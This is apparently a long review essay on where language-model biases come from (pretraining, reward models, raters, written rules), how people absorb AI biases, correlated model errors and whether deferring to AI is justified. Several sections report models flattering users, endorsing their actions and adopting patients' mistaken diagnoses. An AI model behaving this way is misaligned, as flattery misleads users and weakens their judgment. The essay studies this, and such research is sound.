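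Later training affects some biases more than others. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) distinguishes "deep" bias, which was mostly in place after pretraining and then barely changed, from "shallow" bias, which grew at every later stage. The total share of bias was 35.8 percent after training on example answers, 46.2 percent after training on preferences between answers, and 51.5 percent after outcome-based training.

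That last increase is surprising, because rewarding correct answers should in theory reduce errors. Gupta and colleagues likewise report that the final stage of reinforcement learning made models more responsive to misleading hints in almost every comparison. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that practice questions in mathematics or programming rarely contain false hints, so a model that uses everything in the prompt earns higher rewards. It would then do the same when part of the prompt is misleading.

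The gains from outcome-based training may also be narrower than they seem. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) points out that the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models in tests by Knipper and colleagues, but had no comparable advantage on other biases. This fits the results on gambles, where the reasoning models ignored how the researchers described a choice, but it gives no reason to expect the same models to ignore a user's opinion.

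In other cases, later training made models less biased. Hagendorff and colleagues, cited in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that early GPT models had biases typical of quick, intuitive human answers, and that these weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* measured hostility towards other groups and solidarity with one's own in models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on example instructions reduced the hostility but not the solidarity. Models that developers had trained on people's preferences tended to show less of both. Most developers try to prevent hostile answers, and their efforts seem to have worked here.

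Some attitudes may come almost entirely from later training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared pretrained models with their chat versions, using one pair from each of seven developers in the United States, France and China. It had the models take sides in international disputes, with questions in English, French and Chinese. The paper concludes that the bias arose in later training and that the language of the question could amplify it.

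The title claims more than this comparison can show. "Later training" includes the company's rules, its filters and answers written by other models, so a difference between the pretrained model and the chatbot doesn't prove that human raters caused it. As before, it is also unclear whether a pretrained model forced to choose between options understood the task.

Later training also makes a model's answers more uniform. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which tests how well models can estimate the views of groups of people, found that fine-tuned models had more bias but much less variance than pretrained ones. The researchers call this soft evidence and say a more decisive test could apply many kinds of later training to the same pretrained model. Pretrained models are also hard to test, and one version of Gemma 3 gave usable answers to only 19 of 120 questions.

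### Reward models that differ after the same ratings

A reward model should reflect what raters prefer, but developers build it from an existing language model that already has tendencies. Christian and colleagues tested how much these tendencies persist in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

They used 54 prompts, half asking for something good, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asking for something bad. For each prompt, they had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", with those of words for *communion*, such as "friends" and "relationships".

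Compared with reward models built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. An earlier study included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

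The difference is moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Llama's reward models also gave high scores to communion words. On average, their ten highest-scoring answers included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma's.

The same ratings produced different results, so the raters can't have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues found the difference in the probabilities that the language models assign to these words, both before and after fine-tuning. They also compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of many sizes. In every pair, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size, so larger models don't seem to converge on the same values.

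Training on more comparisons can reduce the gap. The researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped changing about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 or more comparisons seemed necessary to overcome it. That was still not enough for reward models built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma. Another team's pair of reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserves parts of the original model and may have preserved the gap too.

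The question of what is the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so the study doesn't show that either model is wrong. It is also uncertain how much a preference between single words affects a page of advice, though earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in slightly longer answers.

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, so if the reward model was also built from one, pretraining influences the chatbot twice. A company could hire a perfectly representative group of raters and still get a chatbot whose values depend partly on which language model it started with.

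### What raters add

Raters do change models, however. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The pretrained models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models also trained on human feedback shifted towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans.

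Early rater groups were small. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. Where they disagreed, the theory predicts that training tends to amplify the majority's preference.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find out how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The dataset links each rating to information about the person who gave it, so researchers can see what a different selection of people would have preferred. People from different backgrounds raised different subjects and favoured different models.

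Changing the raters may still not be enough. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found much more variety in their preferences than in the answers of 21 leading models. When ratings are collected, a model usually writes several answers and a rater picks the best. If all the answers express the same outlook, the rater can't show that she would prefer another one.

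Suppose a developer hires raters from the region where people date events by harvests. The raters compare two assessments of an asylum claim, and both mark the applicant down because she gave no dates. They can choose the better-written assessment or the kinder one, but the reward model can't learn from either choice that the missing dates shouldn't count. Community Alignment addresses this by prompting models for deliberately different answers. It contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the five countries. More varied answers can show that people disagree, but a developer still has to decide whose preference to follow.

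Ratings can also teach a model to flatter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed thousands of comparisons that developers had used for training. A match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer the rater preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct answer. A rater who can't tell which answer is correct has to judge mostly by agreement and style.

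OpenAI saw this happen in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The users giving the ratings had also written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared false beliefs should do the most damage under these conditions.

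Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so raters are not its only cause. The attention heads that Gupta and colleagues studied offer an explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to detect what a user thinks, and the ratings then help determine how much it defers to the user.

Expert raters could catch more factual mistakes, but they wouldn't necessarily catch inconsistent advice. A rater who sees a sensible argument for staying on a call would notice the inconsistency only if she also saw the model's answer to the reversed question. Maier similarly says that people's evaluations of individual answers are not enough to detect such biases, and that developers should use methods from psychology to test for inconsistency. Cheung and colleagues also warn, in a passage that 404 Media quotes, that the intuitions of laypeople and developers can be a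 bad guide to moral AI.

### Written rules and feedback from AI

Developers can rely less on raters by writing down what they want and having a model apply it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. It then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices, called *AI feedback*, replace those of human raters in training the reward model.

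The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer than that early list and includes reasons for most of its guidance. Claude, the model it describes, helps produce training examples and rank answers according to it. Anthropic writes that it hopes Claude's ethics will not be limited by the company's own mistakes or by those of Claude's time and place. On divisive political questions, it asks for balance and for restraint about giving opinions.

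In its Model Spec, which it has revised several times since 2024, OpenAI tells models to take an objective point of view by default and not to flatter users. It also ranks instructions, so that its own rules override those of a business using the model, which in turn override the user's. An asylum office could therefore instruct a model to be strict about missing dates, and the model would normally comply even if an official asked it to be more lenient.

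These rules mostly reflect the judgment of a small number of people at each company. Published rules are better than ratings in one respect, because anyone can read them and object, which isn't possible with the unseen reasons behind 100,000 comparisons. But a model still has to interpret a word like "objective" in each case, and it will do so using whatever it learned about objectivity from its pretraining text and earlier ratings.

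AI feedback can also pass on preferences that models show as judges, such as for longer answers and their own writing, even though no rule mentions these preferences.

Companies have tried to involve the public in setting principles for their models. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had roughly 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the result. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from various countries about how its models should behave, and changed parts of the Model Spec in response. In both cases, the company still chose the questions and decided how to use the answers.

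### Attempts to remove a bias

If a bias comes from pretraining, changing the pretraining data seems the obvious remedy, and Itzhak and colleagues recommend work on this. Christian and colleagues cite studies in which developers made models safer against malicious users by filtering pretraining text. Anchoring would be much harder to filter out than information about weapons, because people's mental shortcuts affect nearly everything they write and aren't confined to documents on one topic.

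Researchers have had more success with narrow changes after pretraining. *CogBias* cites work by Wei and colleagues that reduced sycophancy by training models on artificial examples. Instructions can also help if they give the model the right calculation. Some models choose an option that previously did well compared with its alternatives, even when another option pays more. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence of this bias in a model trained without fine-tuning or human feedback. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, telling models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias.

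General warnings are less reliable. In *CogBias*, prompts that warned against bias greatly reduced the model's tendency to pick the first option in a list. The same prompts helped somewhat with stereotypes and had almost no effect on whether the order of two items changed the model's choice. For errors of judgment such as anchoring, they made answers slightly worse.

*CogBias* also tried to remove biases by changing a model's internal activity, a method called *activation steering*. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers recorded these numbers for prompts that encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut and for prompts that told it not to. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, v. While the model answers a question, they subtract some of it:

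h′ = h − αv

where α controls the strength of the change. In the asylum office, v might be the difference between "first impressions of a witness are usually reliable" and "first impressions of a witness are not reliable". Subtracting it should push the model towards the second attitude without adding anything to the prompt.

The researchers tried this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, with 100 questions for each of four families of bias. Bias scores fell by 26 to 32 percent at the best settings. On 25 tests of other abilities, Llama did almost as well as before. Qwen's scores on these tests fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers steered it against errors of judgment, and by about 11 points when they steered it against errors caused by how information is presented, such as the order of two items. They fell by about 1 point or less when the researchers steered it against stereotypes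 or the preference for first options.

A control experiment makes the success harder to interpret. Pushing the models in random directions also lowered the bias scores, and the researchers' calculated directions did only 1.6 percent better. A direction calculated for one family of bias also worked about as well on the others. Perhaps the biases share a mechanism, as the hints did in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. But almost any disturbance might also disrupt a model's habitual answers, good and bad. Qwen's losses suggest this is at least part of the explanation.

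Gupta and colleagues propose a more precise target, the few attention heads that respond to misleading hints. Disabling those heads completely could also make a model worse at using correct facts that users supply. An official who writes "I think this document is forged" may have examined it, so the model should give her remark some weight. How much depends on what she knows, and the heads alone may not be enough to determine that.

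Someone also has to decide which biases to remove. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's shortcuts often serve them well, and suggests judging each bias by how well it works in practice. A developer could apply this test to anchoring by checking whether a model's estimates become more accurate without it. The test won't work for omission bias, because people disagree about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and measuring results can't settle that. A developer who trains omission bias out of a model takes a side in that dispute, and the choice affects the advice the model gives everyone who asks.

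## What happens to judgment when people rely on AI

A model's bias affects people mainly when someone uses its answers. An official who reads a biased assessment may reject it, copy it, or gradually come to judge cases the way the model does. To find out which happens, researchers have to measure people's judgments before and after they work with an AI.

### How an AI enlarged a small bias and passed it on

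*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 volunteers each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces in each group were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad. The volunteers answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, and most of this bias of 3 percentage points came from the first quarter of the test.

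The researchers then trained an image-recognition network, not a language model, on these 5,000 answers. On new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

The bias grew because the volunteers' answers were noisy as well as biased, with only 63 percent correct. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers and switched 3 percent of them to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53 percent of which were "more sad", it called every group sad. As the theory of imitation predicts, a network that can't learn anything useful from the faces does best by always giving the more common answer.

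New volunteers then worked with the biased network. For each of 300 groups of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs. They switched in 33 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed. They also learned the AI's bias and began applying it in their initial answers, even before they saw the AI's. They had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time when working alone. With the AI, this rose in their initial answers from 50.7 percent in the first 50 trials to 61.4 percent in the last 50.

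For comparison, other volunteers took the network's place and learned from the first group's answers. When they judged new faces alone, they said "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, which is not clearly different from the first group's 53 percent. People who worked with these human partners did not become measurably more biased. In other versions, Glickman and Sharot told participants that the AI was a person, or that the person was an AI.

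| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Switched after a disagreement | Own "more sad" answers, first 50 trials to last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11% | No clear change |

When people disagreed with a human's answer, they gave way about three times as often if they thought an AI had produced it. Both the label and the answers themselves affected how much bias people learned over time. The first two rows differ only in the label, because the AI's answers were the same in both. The first and last rows don't compare equally biased advisers, because the human partners were less biased than the AI.

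### What people learned from an accurate algorithm

In a second experiment, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They worked in turn with three simple programs: one that was always correct, one whose estimates were about 25 points too high on average, and one that made errors of the same average size, but in both directions. Participants again gave their own answer before they saw the program's.

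With the accurate program, people's own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased program, their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. The noisy program produced no clear bias. In longer follow-ups with a single program, the average error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate program, and the bias reached 5.0 points with the biased one.

People can therefore learn either better or worse judgment from an AI. Participants said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found that the two effects were equally large. An official who thinks she has ignored a biased AI's advice may therefore be wrong.

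The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from descriptions. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 percent showed white men. Participants were shown six faces of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a white man in 32 percent of trials before seeing the generated pictures and in 38 percent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

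Nobody tested whether these effects lasted. People also had little to reason about, since they saw the faces and dots only briefly and the AI offered no explanations. An official who reads a full case file has more grounds for disagreeing with an AI, but she will rarely learn whether the AI was right.

### Suggestions that strengthen or reverse a stereotype

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose words to describe the character of strangers in photographs. Earlier research had measured how strongly people associate each word with men or women. Participants first chose alone, and on average picked more stereotypically male words for men and more stereotypically female words for women. They then chose with suggestions they believed came from an AI analysing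 the face.

In the first two experiments, the suggestions were single words the researchers selected in advance. Suggestions that fitted the stereotype increased participants' bias, while suggestions that contradicted it reversed the bias, so that people chose more typically male words for women than for men. The contrary suggestions had less influence. In the second experiment, people's choices showed 46 percent of the bias in the stereotyped suggestions, but only 29 percent of the bias in the contrary ones. People resisted the contrary advice mainly when it concerned men.

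In the later experiments, the researchers replaced the words with short character descriptions by GPT-3.5, which they had steered with stereotyped, contrary or neutral words. The contrary advice was now nearly as effective as the stereotyped advice, at 45 percent compared with 51 percent in the third experiment. The written descriptions seem to have made contrary advice more convincing, but not stereotyped advice.

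Allan and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that safeguards could eliminate human bias. They are partly right, but someone who describes every woman as dominant and every man as gentle because an AI suggested it is still judging people by sex. Neutral descriptions are a better test of whether bias can be removed. They eliminated the participants' bias in the third experiment, where GPT-3.5 had to use the researchers' words, but not in the fourth, where it could write more freely.

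The suggestions were also on the screen while people chose, so the study measured how far people follow advice, whereas the experiments with faces and dots measured what people had learned from it. And participants had no good reason to overrule the AI, since people can tell almost nothing about a stranger's character from a photograph.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Unlike the AI in these experiments, whose bias did not depend on who was using it, a sycophantic model is biased towards the person asking. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors were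 supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The published article reports three experiments, with 2,405 people, on how such advice affects people. A preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI's verdict. On a scale from 1 to 7, those whose AI took their side rated themselves about 2.0 points more in the right than those whose AI agreed with the Reddit users. They were also about 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

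In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that researchers had secretly instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight exchanges, people with the approving AI rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right than those with the disapproving AI, and were 0.5 points less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it 8 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

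The live experiment had no neutral AI, so these differences don't show how far flattery moves people from where they started. The critical AI may have lowered people's opinion of themselves as much as the approving one raised it. We also don't know who was at fault, because the researchers looked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side. They measured people's intentions but not whether anyone apologised.

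The experiment does establish that people's view of their own conduct depended on an instruction they couldn't see. Researchers assigned the AI's instruction at random, so its verdict carried no information about the conflict. Yet participants described the approving AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the approving AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be why it made people less willing to apologise.

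Training on ratings can teach a model to flatter. Because users prefer approval, this training may make the model flatter more, and people who return to the AI will then receive that flattery.

### When a model adopts the user's mistake

An AI model can repeat a user's own error back to them as a second opinion. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated this in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, using 1,273 cases from American medical licensing questions. GPT-4o mini played the patient. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, interviewed this patient over three exchanges and then chose among four possible answers.

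In the ordinary version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed the most plausible wrong answer and stressed the facts that supported it. The patient still mentioned the facts against it, but with less emphasis. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Neutral patient | Mistaken patient | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
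| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 25.8 |

When the patient was mistaken, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing. The stronger models lost much less accuracy, but they would still have made 70 to 85 more errors per 1,000 consultations.

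Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief, and conclude that the models were conforming to the patient. This figure is weak evidence, because each question had three wrong options, so a model choosing among them at random would match the patient's belief a third of the time. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence that the models conformed.

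Lowering the temperature did not prevent the loss, and instructions to watch for bias had limited and inconsistent effects. Having a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, make the final decision from the conversation raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most models. Some of this improvement may have come from o1-mini being better at diagnosis. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The simulated patient never gives up a mistaken belief, which makes it a harder test than many real patients.

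A patient who hears a chatbot repeat a diagnosis she suggested may think she has independent support for it. The same could happen to an official who tells a model what she suspects about an applicant and then asks for its assessment.

### From experiments to real institutions

None of these studies compares an institution's decisions before and after it adopted an AI, so they don't show whether AI made hiring, peer review, benefits decisions or court rulings more or less biased.

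Allan and colleagues explain why such evidence is hard to obtain. Researchers can't ethically put a biased system in charge of real decisions. When an institution does so by accident, commercial secrecy hinders research, and it is difficult to account for how biased its staff already were.

Simply comparing decisions before and after adoption could also mislead. American immigration courts halved their asylum grant rate between August 2024 and August 2025. If one court had introduced an AI tool during that year, a researcher who looked only at its records might have blamed the tool for a nationwide change. A better study would introduce the tool office by office, in random order. Officials would record their own view of each case before seeing the AI's, and investigators would re-examine a sample of decisions from offices with and without the tool. The officials' first views would show whether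 they were learning the AI's biases, and the re-examined cases would show whether decisions had improved.

Some evidence comes from longer use of chatbots, though not in institutions. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Hopkins and colleagues say no one has established a direct causal link between chatbots and the serious mental health harms described in news reports. They call for long-term studies and for monitoring after release, as with medicines.

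### Why a second opinion may not help

An institution that can't tell which of its decisions are wrong can ask for a second opinion, but this helps less if both advisers make the same mistakes.

Suppose each asylum official reaches the wrong decision in 20 percent of cases. A second official reviews every case, and if the two disagree, a full investigation finds the right answer. An error then goes uncorrected only if both officials make it. If their errors are independent, that happens in 4 percent of cases (20 percent of 20 percent).

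If a model is wrong in only 10 percent of cases but gives the same answer every time, asking it again corrects none of its errors. If a second, equally accurate model repeats 60 percent of those errors, 6 percent of cases are still wrong. Each model makes half as many errors as an official, but together the two models let through more errors than the two officials do.

This comparison overstates how well the officials do, because people who have the same training and culture and read the same newspaper also make some of the same errors. If the second official repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 10 percent of cases are still wrong. The two models do better than the two officials once the officials repeat more than 30 percent of each other's errors. The table also shows the percentage of cases that need a full investigation.

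| Advisers | Errors that survive | Cases to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Two officials, independent errors | 4% | 32% |
| Two officials, half of errors repeated | 10% | 20% |
| One model asked twice | 10% | 0% |
| Two models, 60 percent of errors repeated | 6% | 8% |
| An official and a model, independent errors | 2% | 26% |
| An official and a model that repeats 40 percent of her errors | 8% | 14% |

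An official and a model work best together when their errors are independent. But a model that learned from people like the official will probably share some of her errors, and when both make the same error, they agree and no one investigates. A low rate of disagreement may therefore show only that the official and the model are alike, not that their judgments are good.

Deference also weakens the official's check on the model, even when it makes her more accurate. Suppose their errors start out independent, but she sees the model's answer before she decides and adopts it in a third of their disagreements, close to the rate at which Glickman and Sharot's volunteers switched. Her own error rate falls from 20 to about 17 percent, because the model is usually right when they disagree. But the share of cases in which both are wrong rises from 2 to about 4.7 percent, because she also adopts some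 of its mistakes.

Recording her answer first would prevent this in any single case, but it might not preserve her independence over hundreds of cases, since the volunteers' first answers also drifted towards the AI's.

### How often models make the same mistake

The 60 percent in the example is an assumption. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured a related rate using two large sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. The average was 60 percent in the first set and 42 percent in the second, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent and 13 percent.

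That 60 percent covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so the share of one model's errors that another repeats is lower. If the second model misses half of the questions that the first one misses, and chooses the same wrong option on 60 percent of those, it repeats 30 percent of the first model's errors.

Among the 71 models, those from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but accuracy made a larger difference. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The figure would be about 74 percent for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The judgments of the best models from two rival companies may therefore be less independent than they seem.

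Shared training text is one possible reason that models make the same mistakes. Another, as Kim and colleagues point out, is that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may converge on the most reasonable one. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the number of shared mistakes, because two models that correctly answered a wrongly marked question would be counted as making the same mistake.

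In a hiring simulation, 20 models rated 60 real résumés for 30 jobs, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, fewer than 1 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable for the job, but an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another firm's model to correct the error.

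However, using a more diverse set of models didn't always lead to better hiring outcomes. When each firm could hire only one person, firms that used the latest models hired the best applicants, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen models did. Applicants who found a job were also more likely to get one they preferred when all the firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

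Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

### Beliefs that circulate between a model and its users

In the second-opinion example, the advisers' errors stay fixed, but in practice people learn from models, and developers train later models on what people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to find out when it would lead a population to a false belief.

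In their model, users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making her own imperfect measurements and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which she uses to update her own belief. She mistakenly treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes what she told the AI. She therefore counts her own evidence twice and reports her inflated confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone.

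The outcome depends on how much the AI and the users trust one another. If there are n users, the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂, the group settles on a false estimate when

n · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as informative. With 100 users, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough.

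Each time old evidence goes round the loop, its weight is multiplied by n · λ₁ · λ₂. If this product is 0.9, the weight of an early measurement shrinks and new measurements correct it. If it is 1.1, the weight is about 117 times as great after 50 rounds. New evidence arrives at a steady rate and can't outweigh the old evidence, so the chance errors in the first few measurements become permanent while everyone grows more confident.

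The users in this model never wonder why they have become so certain, and their trust doesn't fall as the group grows, although Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real people's trust tends to. The model also leaves out fact-checking and training against checked outcomes, which both bring in information from outside the loop. An asylum office would often lack such information. If officials decided cases with an AI model's help and a developer trained the next model on those decisions, the new model's agreement with the officials would partly reflect the old model's influence on them.

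The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on four political and social questions, as well as an authority that summarised their views and reported back to them. In the example shown, on the legacy of an American Supreme Court judge, the group started in two opposing camps, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone held the same view. Since one model played every part, the agreement may reflect that model's tendencies as well as the loop.

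The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after some new versions were released and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In other cases variety rose over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models. A new version can also attract different users or lead existing ones to use it for different tasks, so a change in the messages doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's beliefs have changed.

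## Whether the evidence supports deferring to AI

The argument for deference has three premises:

1. People judge with bias.
2. The AI judges with less bias.
3. Whoever judges with less bias should decide.

If all three are true, the AI should decide. Supporters of *artificial moral advisors*, programs that would help people think through moral problems, have a similar hope. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that they expect such programs to be more consistent and impartial than human advisers, because the programs would have no personal prejudices and could process more information.

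People judge with bias, and whether an AI has less of it depends on the task and on the people it is compared with. The wording of a gamble barely affects the choices of recent reasoning models, while chatbots from 2024 favoured inaction more than ordinary people did. In Liu's court cases, prestige swayed most of the models less than it sways people, but a victim's misfortune swayed most of them more. Whether such a model is less biased overall depends on how much each bias matters in court, which test scores can't determine.

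The word "bias" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Suppose a minister cites probability puzzles to show that people are more biased than an AI, then lets the AI decide asylum claims. The puzzles have agreed answers, but asylum decisions often depend on disputed values. The same problem arises with organ transplants. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had models choose between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and found that the models' choices differed systematically from people's. We can't tell whether the models or the people were less biased without first deciding whether a patient's drinking should count.

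Even with an agreed standard, the less biased judge may make larger errors overall. In the asylum example at the start, the model was slightly more biased than the officials but had a smaller mean squared error, because its scores didn't vary. Under the third premise, the officials should decide. A supporter of AI would do better to argue that whoever makes smaller errors should decide.

People want more than a correct decision. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if an AI could check its own work perfectly, important decisions would still need a person who understands the result and accepts responsibility for it. According to *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people faced with a moral wrong want to ask questions, get an explanation and hold someone responsible. Deference makes all this harder, but one has to weigh that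 drawback against the errors it prevents, because knowing who is responsible does little for an applicant wrongly sent back into danger.

An official can also consult a more accurate model without deferring to it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses the view that an AI's output should be a *contributory reason*, which a person weighs with other reasons, and should not replace her judgment. In the earlier example, the official was wrong in 20 percent of cases and the model in 10 percent, with independent errors. They disagree in 26 percent of cases, and the model is right in 69 percent of those disagreements. Weighing the model's answer is therefore more accurate than deferring to it only if the official resolves more than 69 percent of the disagreements correctly. She might do so if she has seen the applicant or handled a document when the model has only a description of it. If she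 has nothing to add, she will make fewer mistakes by deferring.

### Finding and fixing bias in a machine

The best argument for deference is that models' biases, though real, are easier to deal with than people's. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he co-authored. For the first, published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand spent months faxing fictitious résumés in response to real job advertisements, and set up phone numbers with voicemail for the replies. They found that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by 50 percent. The second examined the hospital algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs. For that study, the researchers only had to compute what the algorithm would do with hundreds of thousands of patients and compare the results by race.

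The algorithm's bias was also easier to correct than the bias in the résumé study. The résumé study found bias on average but didn't show that any one firm was at fault, and training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. The researchers built a corrected prototype of the algorithm, as did the manufacturer. They then offered health systems free help replacing their own versions, and many accepted. Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair* quotes Mullainathan as saying that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about human decisions.

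In a 2018 paper, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that people who build an algorithm have to be specific, which exposes trade-offs between values that a human decision-maker can leave vague.

A language model has some of the same advantages. An auditor can give it 10,000 asylum files twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, whereas an official would soon notice the test. If a correction works, every office that uses the model gets it at once. The training text also contains probability theory, research on cognitive bias, and centuries of moral argument against prejudice, all of which can help correct bias. No official has read more than a tiny part of this material. Models have evidently learned some of it, since they allow for false alarms in medical screening better than most people do.

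However, the hospital algorithm had one faulty part, its use of cost as a measure of need. Nobody can identify a single part of a language model that makes it rate a story without dates as less credible. Corrections to language models also transfer poorly from one setting to another, as happened with the instructions against bias in hiring.

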